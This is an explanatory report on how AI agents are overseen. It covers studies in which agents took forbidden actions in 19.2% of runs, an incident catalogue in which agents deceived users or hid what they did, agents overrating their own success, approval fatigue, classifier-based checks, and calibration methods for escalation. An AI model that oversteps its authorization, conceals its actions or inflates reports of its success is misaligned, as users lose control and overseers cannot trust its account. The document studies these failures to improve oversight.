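### Exceeding authority in 19.2% of runs

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep in a controlled setting, which individual incidents can't show. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and other institutions, collected 44 real cases and developed them into 286 tasks, in areas from travel to healthcare. For each task, they specified the user's request, what would count as finishing it and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the agent may consult a developer forum about an error but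 may not post there from the user's account.

The agents were technically able to take the forbidden actions, but could always finish the task without them. They could also ask a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any proposal to take a forbidden action. The researchers ran four models in three harnesses, with low and high reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of them. The table breaks this rate down by whether the agent asked the user anything before finishing.

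| Model | Runs with a question | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, with a question | Overstepped, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 15.4% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 17.9% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8% | 19.6% | 2.1% | 21.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 30% | 23.7% | 18.4% | 25.9% |

In 68% of the runs where an agent both overstepped and asked a question, the first question came after the first forbidden action. Agents overstepped in about 5% of the runs where they asked a question before doing anything forbidden, and in about 25% of the rest. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps early has had less opportunity to ask first, and agents may ask more often when the limits of a task are easy to see.

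Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around 14 kinds of pressure. Some come from the user's instructions, such as a vague scope or an old order that still seems to apply. Others come from the surroundings, such as an urgent item just outside the task or a shortcut past a slow approved procedure. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures like these and in 17.6% when an attacker had planted instructions or forged an approval. More reasoning made no difference overall, and agents were not clearly more careful when the forbidden action would do direct harm.

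Overestimating success can't explain most of these results, though the study didn't measure confidence. Three of the four models finished about 95% of their tasks, and agents overstepped in 19% of the runs they finished. An agent that gave itself a 95% chance of finishing would have been about right, and would have had no reason to ask. It could still have been too sure of what the user had authorised, or never have considered what was authorised.

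The researchers designed every task to tempt the agent, so the 19.2% figure is not a rate for everyday use. The paper goes too far in remarking that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one.

### Sorting the cases

Some agents knowingly exceed their authority. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent also deceived someone or hid what it had done. METR selected for deliberate violations, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate what share of unauthorised actions is deliberate.

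The table sorts the cases by their most likely cause. None clearly involves an agent with a goal of its own, since even the models that Anthropic called misaligned were trying to complete their assigned tasks.

| Most likely cause | Cases | Would better-calibrated estimates have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Too sure of a mistaken belief about the target | Guessed job name, unreleased research model | Probably |
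| Too sure of having permission | Deleted remote branches, Claude Opus 4.7 | Only estimates of permission, not of success |
| Mistaken belief and disregard for risk | Claude Mythos 5 | Not enough on their own |
| Pushing past a known barrier | Credential search, skipped safety check | Probably not |
| Lost or incomplete instruction | OpenClaw, false police tip | No |
| No working way to stop | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably not |
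| Knowing violation | METR's catalogue | No |

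## What the overseer sees when the agent chooses what to raise

When an agent decides which tasks to bring to a human, the human mostly judges it by those tasks. Suppose a company gives its agent 100 database tasks, 30 of which will fail unless somebody steps in. The agent asks an engineer about 10 of them, 8 of which would have failed. She sees an excellent record, because four in five questions prevented a failure. The agent runs the other 90 tasks without asking, and 22 of them fail.

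The agent raised only 27% of the failures (8 of 30), but the engineer can't work this out because she knows about only 8 of them. An agent with a much better sense of its limits could even look slightly worse to her:

| | Overconfident agent | More cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 10 | 40 |
| Questions that prevented a failure | 8 (80%) | 28 (70%) |
| Failures nobody reviewed | 22 | 2 |
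| Total loss, if an error counts 4 and a question 1 | 98 | 48 |

The cautious agent interrupts her four times as often, and a smaller share of its questions turn out to be useful. Yet it halves the loss. Asking about all 100 tasks would give a loss of 100, so the overconfident agent's well-chosen questions save the company almost nothing. (These figures assume that she always answers correctly.)

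The agent's questions give the overseer no reason to examine the 90 tasks it didn't raise, though a random sample of ten would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

### Errors that correct nothing

Suppose the company retrains the agent on the engineer's answers. Those answers cover only the ten tasks the agent already doubted, and none of the 90 it was confident about. If the company counts a task as a success whenever nobody complains, it will record all 90 confident tasks as successes, when only 68 were. Training on those records would make the agent more overconfident. Some failures will surface later, perhaps when a parcel goes to a customer's old address, but somebody then has to trace the mistake back to the agent.

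The engineer's trust goes uncorrected in the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the other two. Participants had been warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but they still handed over the code with the silent defect unfixed in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

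A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so the true drop could be far smaller. If the drop is real, someone overseeing an agent whose errors stay hidden also misses the reminders that would make her check.

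Halfway through the experiment, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had actually performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the gain because everyone received the feedback. Participants' average confidence hardly changed (from 4.17 to 4.09), so an overseer's stated confidence would have been a poor sign of whether her checking had improved. The time she spent would have been a better sign, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed.

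### How stated confidence changes reliance and checking

An agent could attach a confidence level to every task, including those it doesn't raise, so that the engineer could check the ones with low confidence. This works only if the confidence levels are accurate and people interpret them sensibly.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers separated right from wrong much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

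The researchers then varied the wording of the answers. People were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" and more confident in those that began with "I am sure." Longer explanations also raised people's confidence but didn't make them better at spotting errors. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

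However, matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it, their answers were right 33% of the time, while the model's were right 39% of the time. An engineer who knows her own database should do better, but a warning helps her only if she can find out what is wrong.

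Inflated confidence makes the problem worse because most people do not notice it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that only 26% of participants working with an overconfident AI recognised that its stated confidence was too high. Participants in this group adopted the AI's advice 70% of the time, compared with 57% for those working with a well-calibrated AI. Their rate of misuse, meaning reliance on wrong advice, was 41%, compared with 28%.

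The harm from overconfident wording depends on both the model and the reader. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) multiplies how often a model words wrong answers confidently by how often people rely on such wording, which was about 65% of the time. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. People can trust a strong model's confident wording just as readily and be harmed less, because the model is wrong less often.

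More detailed uncertainty scores can lead people to check a model's answers less. For *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each reasoning step or each word, and a control group saw none. People who saw scores for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the control group. Scores for each word made people agree with the model more often. No display improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%. The researchers suggest that people who saw scores for each step felt able to judge the answer without outside help. If so, a detailed display from an overconfident agent could discourage the checks that would reveal its overconfidence.

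Studies with agents are fewer and much smaller. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant asked for a pizza, and the agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held two. On a harder task, comparing annual passes with day tickets for an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer that the human hadn't corrected.

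The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. But an agent can have a plausible plan and still carry it out badly. In one task, the agent never scrolled down to the part of the page it needed.

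### Approving every action

If the engineer can't trust the agent to choose what she sees, she could approve every action herself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this approach. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the article announced that an automatic check would replace step-by-step approval as the default for many subscribers.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the wording of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. A classifier that automatically reviews each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier allowed,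 so human review and the classifier together would have stopped 943.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes the decline to habit, which is plausible, although people who get through 50 prompts may also have clicked through them faster from the start. But even early on, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so habit can explain only a small part of the failure.

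The testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so an engineer guarding her own production database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and she usually wouldn't be. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the classifier would have stopped.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

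Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove that they have stopped reading the prompts, since most of the commands are probably safe. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading it. A plan also describes what the agent intends in terms that the user can judge, which a command often doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, traces 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effects. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run a setup script, and approving the request authorised whatever the script contained. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval.

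People do much better when prompts are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language.

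| Who decided what to raise | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed approval | 18 | 60% |
| A model | 10 | 54% |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 11 | 40% |

Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, over four times the testers' rate. One likely reason is that participants should have refused seven of the 18 prompts, whereas each tester saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. The unrequested actions were also milder than that command, and participants may have approved some deliberately. For example, most let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that few people would mind.

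The middle row separates the agent's choice of what to raise from the human's response. The model raised all seven unrequested actions, so its selection missed nothing, and people still approved nearly half of them. Letting users write their own rules didn't help, because they set 81% of the rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. (The comparison with this group is a little weaker, because Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment.)

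Suppose the engineer answers the overconfident agent's ten questions carefully and stops all 8 failures among them. Reviewing all 100 tasks would stop more failures only if she caught more than 27% of the 30. At a catch rate of 13.6% she would stop only 4, and at 60% she would stop 18, so many failures would get through in either case. The experiments measured responses to dangerous commands and unrequested actions, so neither rate carries over directly to failed database tasks.

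*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a related argument about two safety filters, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The reviewer who sees five may stop more harm, though most people would think the other filter safer, because each routine prompt uses up attention needed for a dangerous action. This holds only if the dangerous action is among the five.

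*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft argued for escalating only actions that are uncertain or have a higher impact. A company can list many high-impact actions in advance, such as deleting a table, but it is harder to tell from outside the agent which actions are uncertain. If the agent's own estimate decides this, an overconfident agent will still fail to escalate the cases it is wrongly sure about.

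### How often agents ask and people interrupt

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions one by one than newer users, but interrupted the agent more often. The company interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and it argues against rules that would require a human to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though its later experiment supports it.

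Users interrupt for reasons besides catching mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got what they needed, or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, who interrupt in about 9% of turns, they correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns. They may also interrupt more because they take on harder work.

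Humans seem to be less involved when agents work on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the records sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving each step is less practical on long tasks because there are more steps. But agents are also more likely to fail on complex tasks, so more of the oversight there depends on what the agent chooses to raise.

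Less supervision may be justified if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and models tend to overrate finished work, as Kaddour and colleagues found with coding agents. A rise in self-judged success is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than a rising pass rate on hidden tests.

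Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, but an agent could do that and still choose its questions badly. Suppose 50 of the company's 100 tasks are simple and 50 are complex, and 5 of the simple ones and 25 of the complex ones will fail. An agent asks about 3 simple tasks and 7 complex ones, chosen at random within each group. It asks more than twice as often about complex tasks, as Claude Code does, and asks ten questions in total, the same number as the overconfident agent. On average, it raises about 4 of the 30 failures, half as many as the overconfident agent and only slightly more than if it had ignored complexity.

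To tell these agents apart, the company would have to know how the unraised tasks turned out.

### Several agents and one person

When an engineer runs several agents, each agent's question also delays her answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. It can search old records for the answer, ask the manager, or work on parts of the job that don't depend on it. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

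Let *p* be the probability that the answer is in the records, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, this starts at 30%, falls to 21% after one failure and reaches 4% after four, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

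An agent with nothing else to do follows two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. The asking threshold is the number of failures after which it sends its question. The other threshold tells it when to stop searching while it waits for a reply. Until then it keeps looking whenever the manager is unavailable, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. A further search is worthwhile while

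chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search

In the paper's example, the manager is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. Each period of waiting costs 1 and the answer costs another 1, for an expected total of 3. A search costs 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 0.1/3, or 3.3%. With that threshold, a waiting agent gives up after five failures.

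When the agent should ask also depends on the penalty for interrupting the manager. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 8, the agent should ask after three failures, and if it is 60, after six. At 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would after asking, because finding the answer first avoids the interruption.

Having other useful work makes asking early more attractive, because the agent can do that work while it waits for an answer. In a version where one search settles whether the records hold the answer, with a 50% chance that they do, an agent with nothing else to do searches first and needs the manager half the time. If it has one unit of other work, it does best to ask immediately, even though this raises the chance that she has to answer to 75%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a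 poor measure of how well an agent uses human attention.

The loss from sharing the manager is simplest to calculate when two agents are both stuck until she replies. She should answer the more urgent one first, and the other then waits for her next free period. If each period of delay loses 4 units of value on the more urgent task and 1 on the other, and she is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods, so sharing her loses 2 units.

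With more agents, urgency alone can give the wrong order. In another example from the paper, the manager is always available and three agents have nothing left to do but get their answers:

| Task | Cost of a period's delay | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only agents A and B are waiting, the overseer should answer A first. If C is also waiting, she should answer B first and leave A to search, because A will probably find its own answer, which frees her next period for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score that each agent works out from its own situation could produce both orders, and the waiting questions have to be compared together.

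The researchers built a policy that adds up the delays each pair of tasks causes. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking. In a small trial with GPT-6.1 Sol as the purchasing agents, the policy made a difference only when the manager's time was scarce and searching was expensive.

The model assumes that every agent knows when it lacks something and never acts on a guess, so overconfidence can do little harm. In the example with two thresholds, an agent that thought the answer was 90% likely to be in the records, when the true figure is 60%, would keep searching until seven attempts had failed instead of five. That wastes at most 0.2 while it waits for a reply. When the researchers fed their policy wrong probabilities in four-task cases, its average cost stayed within 0.74%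 of the best possible, though a few cases lost about 10%. But an agent merging address columns can also guess that the newer column is right and carry on. The manager then has a shorter queue and answers other agents faster, but the wrong addresses go into the database.

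## Designs that do not rely on the agent's stated confidence

An agent that claims to be 95% sure may be right only half the time, so several designs don't use its stated confidence to decide whether it should act or escalate. Some replace it with an estimate based on past results or on the record of the agent's work. Others leave out the chance of success and base the decision on what the action would do or whether the user authorised it.

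### Setting the threshold from past results

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for such cases. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
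2. The model gives each label a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human to choose.

Conformal prediction, the statistical method for setting the cutoff, can tolerate badly wrong probabilities from the model because it uses past cases in which the right option is known. Each past case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. With *N* cases and a tolerated failure rate ε, the method ranks the scores from lowest to highest and selects the score at position (*N* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number. The cutoff is 1 minus that score.

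Suppose the company has nine past database jobs for which an engineer recorded the right step:

| Probability given to the right step | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If the company tolerates failure in 20% of jobs, it uses the eighth score in the ranking, since 10 × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.70, so the cutoff is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. For the address merge, the agent gives a probability of 0.62 to keeping the newer address, 0.33 to keeping the older one and 0.05 to keeping both. Two options reach the cutoff, so the agent asks. On another job the probabilities are 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05. Only one option reaches the cutoff, so the agent goes ahead.

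At a tolerance of 10%, the cutoff falls to 0.10 and the agent asks about both jobs. At 5%, the method uses the tenth-lowest score, but there are only nine, so the agent has to ask every time. A tolerance of 1% requires at least 99 past cases.

The method works because a new job from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places when its score is ranked with the nine past scores. At least 80% of the time, its score is no higher than the eighth-lowest past score, so the right option reaches the cutoff. This holds even if the model is overconfident. A model that often gives the right option a low probability gets high scores, which lower the cutoff and lead to more questions. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards options D and E. It still met a target of 85% correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's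 PaLM 2.

For a job with several steps, the system scores each past job by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole job. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, a robot arm completed 74%, compared with a target of 75% and a rate of 38% without help. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all jobs, including those where the agent asked for help, so failures can be much more common among the jobs it did alone. In a kitchen experiment with PaLM 2, the robot acted without help in 33% of cases, and 13% of all its plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans were in cases where it acted without help, 39% of those cases went wrong. The true share may be far lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out 39%.

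Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied a related method to agents that operate a phone. A separately trained model scores the risk of each tap before it happens. Given *n* past actions labelled harmful or harmless, and a tolerated rate of harm α, the system picks the highest risk cutoff for which

(harmful past actions at or below the cutoff + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The paper interprets an α of 1% as meaning that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. This overstates the guarantee, because the formula divides by all proposed actions, including the ones the system blocks. If the agent carries out only one in ten proposed actions, up to 10% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

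CORA's results are also mixed. On 150 harmful phone tasks, the same agent achieved the right outcome in 80% of cases with CORA and 44% without it, but its rate of harmful actions was slightly higher with CORA, at 4.4% compared with 3.6%. On another test, CORA raised false alarms in 54% of safe cases.

KnowNo's guarantee also needs a human who always picks the right option and a robot that can carry it out. In the kitchen tests, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

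Most importantly, new jobs have to resemble the old ones. Suppose the company moves its agent to an older database, where the right option reaches the 0.30 cutoff in 60% of jobs instead of 80%. The engineer won't know until she checks the results. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports tests of language models that can abstain from decisions, using data unlike the calibration data. A standard conformal threshold exceeded a 5% error target in 13 of 27 tests and a 10% target in 9. Some of these violations may not be due to the new data, because a standard threshold doesn't guarantee a particular error rate on the cases the model decides. The paper's method reduced the violations to 6 and 3.

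Feng and colleagues partly correct for differences between past and future work by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the expected work. If a banking app accounts for 5% of past actions and 20% of future ones, each past action in that app counts four times. This helps only with differences that somebody has noticed and can measure.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) uses separate thresholds for different parts of a tool call, such as its target and its credentials. In eight tests with new attacks or different models, these thresholds always stayed within their limits, while a single pooled threshold did so 42.5 percentage points less often. But on familiar data, if flagged calls were rejected, agents would have completed only about 10% of tasks, compared with 27% under a simpler threshold. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) adds a drift alarm that can send a job to a human while the agent is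 still working. After an alarm, somebody has to label new cases to restore the guarantee.

### Estimating success from the record of the work

A language model gives a probability to every token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. These probabilities can waver even when the finished answer sounds certain. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use them to estimate whether an agent's run succeeded, without asking the agent. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, turns the probabilities from the whole run into 48 numbers, which fall into four groups:

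- Changes between steps, such as a sudden drop in confidence.
- Stability within a step.
- Confidence in the first and last steps.
- The run's structure, such as how many steps it took and how long they were.

A simple formula then combines the 48 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄₈, into an estimated probability of success:

1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₄₈*x*₄₈ + *b*))

The researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to past runs with known results. A reduced version of the formula drops the less useful numbers. A simple formula is an advantage because agent runs are expensive to collect and label. With 100 to 400 runs, the formula had lower average error than neural networks, and its results varied much less.

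The table compares the reduced version with agents' stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

| | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, from the record | AUROC, stated | AUROC, from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
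| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the first two sets, the method improved both discrimination and calibration. On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration became nearly perfect, but discrimination, measured by AUROC, hardly changed. Most of the calibration gain there probably came from learning that the agent usually fails.

The most informative single measure was usually of the first or last step. On the science questions, such measures mattered most. On SimpleQA, where an agent can go wrong while searching or while writing up what it found, the useful signals were spread more evenly. No group of measures was enough by itself.

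The formula could be fitted to one kind of work and reused on another when the tasks were similar. Weights fitted to SimpleQA gave a calibration error of 0.07 on another set of factual questions, slightly better than weights fitted to that set, but the error rose to 0.30 on GPQA. Weights fitted to multiple-choice exam questions did even worse on Humanity's Last Exam, with an error of 0.50 compared with 0.03 for weights fitted to that exam. Their AUROC was just as good, which means they ranked the runs equally well, but they did not account for how much harder the new questions were. A modest number of labelled results would fix that kind of error.

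The researchers also fitted one general version to seven sets of questions and tried it on GAIA, a test of planning and tool use that was not among the seven. Its calibration error was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a version fitted to GAIA itself, and they describe it as a possible universal reliability layer. That description is premature, because the general version's Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every task a 50% chance of success.

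Another practical limit is that many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities. The main tests also used completed runs, when any damage is already done. Like any estimate of success, the result doesn't show whether the agent had permission to act.

### Deciding during the task

Shaikh studied when a small model should stop partway through its work and hand over to a stronger one. At each step, a program updates *B*, the small model's chance of eventually being right, from signals such as its token probabilities. Let *q* be the stronger model's chance of being right, γ the price of handing over, κ the price of each further step and *L* the loss from a wrong answer. If the small model had to choose now between handing over and finishing alone, it should hand over when

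*B* < *q* − γ/*L* + (steps remaining × κ)/*L*

This is the earlier rule for a fallible helper, with an extra term for the remaining work. But the model can also work a little longer and check whether the estimate changes.

Suppose *B* is 60%, *q* is 90%, γ is 0.15 and a wrong answer loses 1. Handing over now has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, and finishing alone has one of 0.40. Suppose also that one more step, at a price of 0.002, will move the estimate to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. At 90% the model should finish, with an expected loss of 0.10. At 30% it should hand over, with the same 0.25 as before. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 0.002 + (0.10 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.18, which beats both alternatives. (This leaves out the price of any later steps.)

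The optimal-stopping rule extends this reasoning to every step, working backwards from the last one, where the model can only answer or hand over. In Shaikh's simulation of 40-step runs, the resulting threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it jumped to 75%. A rule that ignored the value of waiting handed over 68% of the questions and got 93.4% right. Optimal stopping handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and was cheaper to run. The best fixed threshold got 95.8% right at the same running cost as optimal stopping, so most of the benefit doesn't require the full calculation.

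The simulation also included failing runs whose signals looked like those of successful ones. When 30% of failures were of this kind, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of questions handed over fell from 47% to 37%, although the small model needed just as much help as before. The rule does not use the agent's stated confidence, but it still hands over too few questions when the signals it uses instead overestimate success.

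Shaikh also tested real models on 257 short Python tasks, using a fixed threshold. The small model solved 62% alone and the larger one 81%. With handovers, the pair solved about 75%, and the small model stopped, on average, 29% of the way through the tasks it handed over. The pair generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model alone, but this comparison understates the pair's computing use because the larger model needs more computing per token. At the start of a run, the estimate predicted success no better than chance, and its AUROC reached 0.76 only by the end, so stopping early means deciding on weaker evidence.

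### When handing over would not help

Shaikh concludes that improving calibration matters more than refining the decision rule. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that calibration alone can't solve the problem. Two runs may have the same 80% chance of failure, but a helper could rescue only one of them. The agent should hand over that run and abandon the other, but no threshold on the chance of failure can separate them.

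They tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They replayed each run to a chosen point and then tried three continuations: letting the agent carry on, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among runs with a predicted chance of failure above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Rescaling the agents' confidence cut its calibration error from 0.46 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

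The researchers then kept the same model and the same inputs but trained it to predict how much a handover would achieve. The average loss compared with the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller trained on the results of handovers used the helper in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%, while a controller that predicted failure used it in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the helper was often too weak to change the result.

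The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Shaikh's theory assumes that the stronger model is equally reliable on every question, so only the small model's chance of failure matters in deciding when to hand over. His coding test did not meet that assumption, because the stronger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed. A company should therefore record what happened after each handover as well as whether the agent was about to fail. It can't replay a live database to try every alternative, so it would take longer than the researchers did to learn when a handover helps.

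### Requiring approval because of the consequences

When errors are serious enough, even a perfect estimate of the agent's chance of success helps little. In the earlier example where an error was 100 times as bad as a question, a perfectly calibrated agent lost only 0.005 less per task than an agent that always asked. A company can therefore require approval for the agent's most dangerous actions, however confident it is, and give up very little. The company gives up more when the agent performs a dangerous action constantly and almost never gets it wrong.

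According to Anthropic's documentation, an "ask" rule in Claude Code always prompts a human, and a "deny" rule blocks the action. Both apply before any model judges the action. The documentation recommends a deny rule for anything that should never run, whatever the user wants. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, deny recursive deletes outright. One of them also goes back to approving actions by hand when the work affects other teams.

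The guidance sorts actions mainly by whether they are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's environment. By default, it treats any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive. Microsoft's position in the Singapore Consensus also covers uncertain actions, which a rule based on consequences leaves out.

An agent can easily get around a fixed rule by accident. A rule that requires approval for "git push", the command that uploads code, misses the same command with an option between the two words. Many of the instructions people write for agents also can't be expressed as fixed rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared written security instructions with the permission patterns that Claude Code can enforce. An automatic classifier estimated that the patterns could cover 16.6% of the instructions, and even this was probably too high, judging by human labels. For example,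 no pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because it would have to inspect the content of the files.

In Feng and colleagues' tests of phone agents, a gate with handwritten rules intervened needlessly in 46% of cases, and the harm rate was 24%, compared with under 4% without the gate. They blame rules that don't fit varied and changing screens. It is odd that a gate would make an agent more harmful, so the 24% may partly reflect how they counted harm, but the needless interruptions are a problem either way. Anthropic's tester study suggests that requiring a long list of approvals can also defeat their purpose.

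### A separate check on each action

Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to a second model. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Read-only tools, edits to files inside the project and commands that the user has specifically allowed run without a check. Anthropic exempts the edits because version control lets people review them later. Most other actions go to the second model, including shell commands, web requests and work delegated to other agents.

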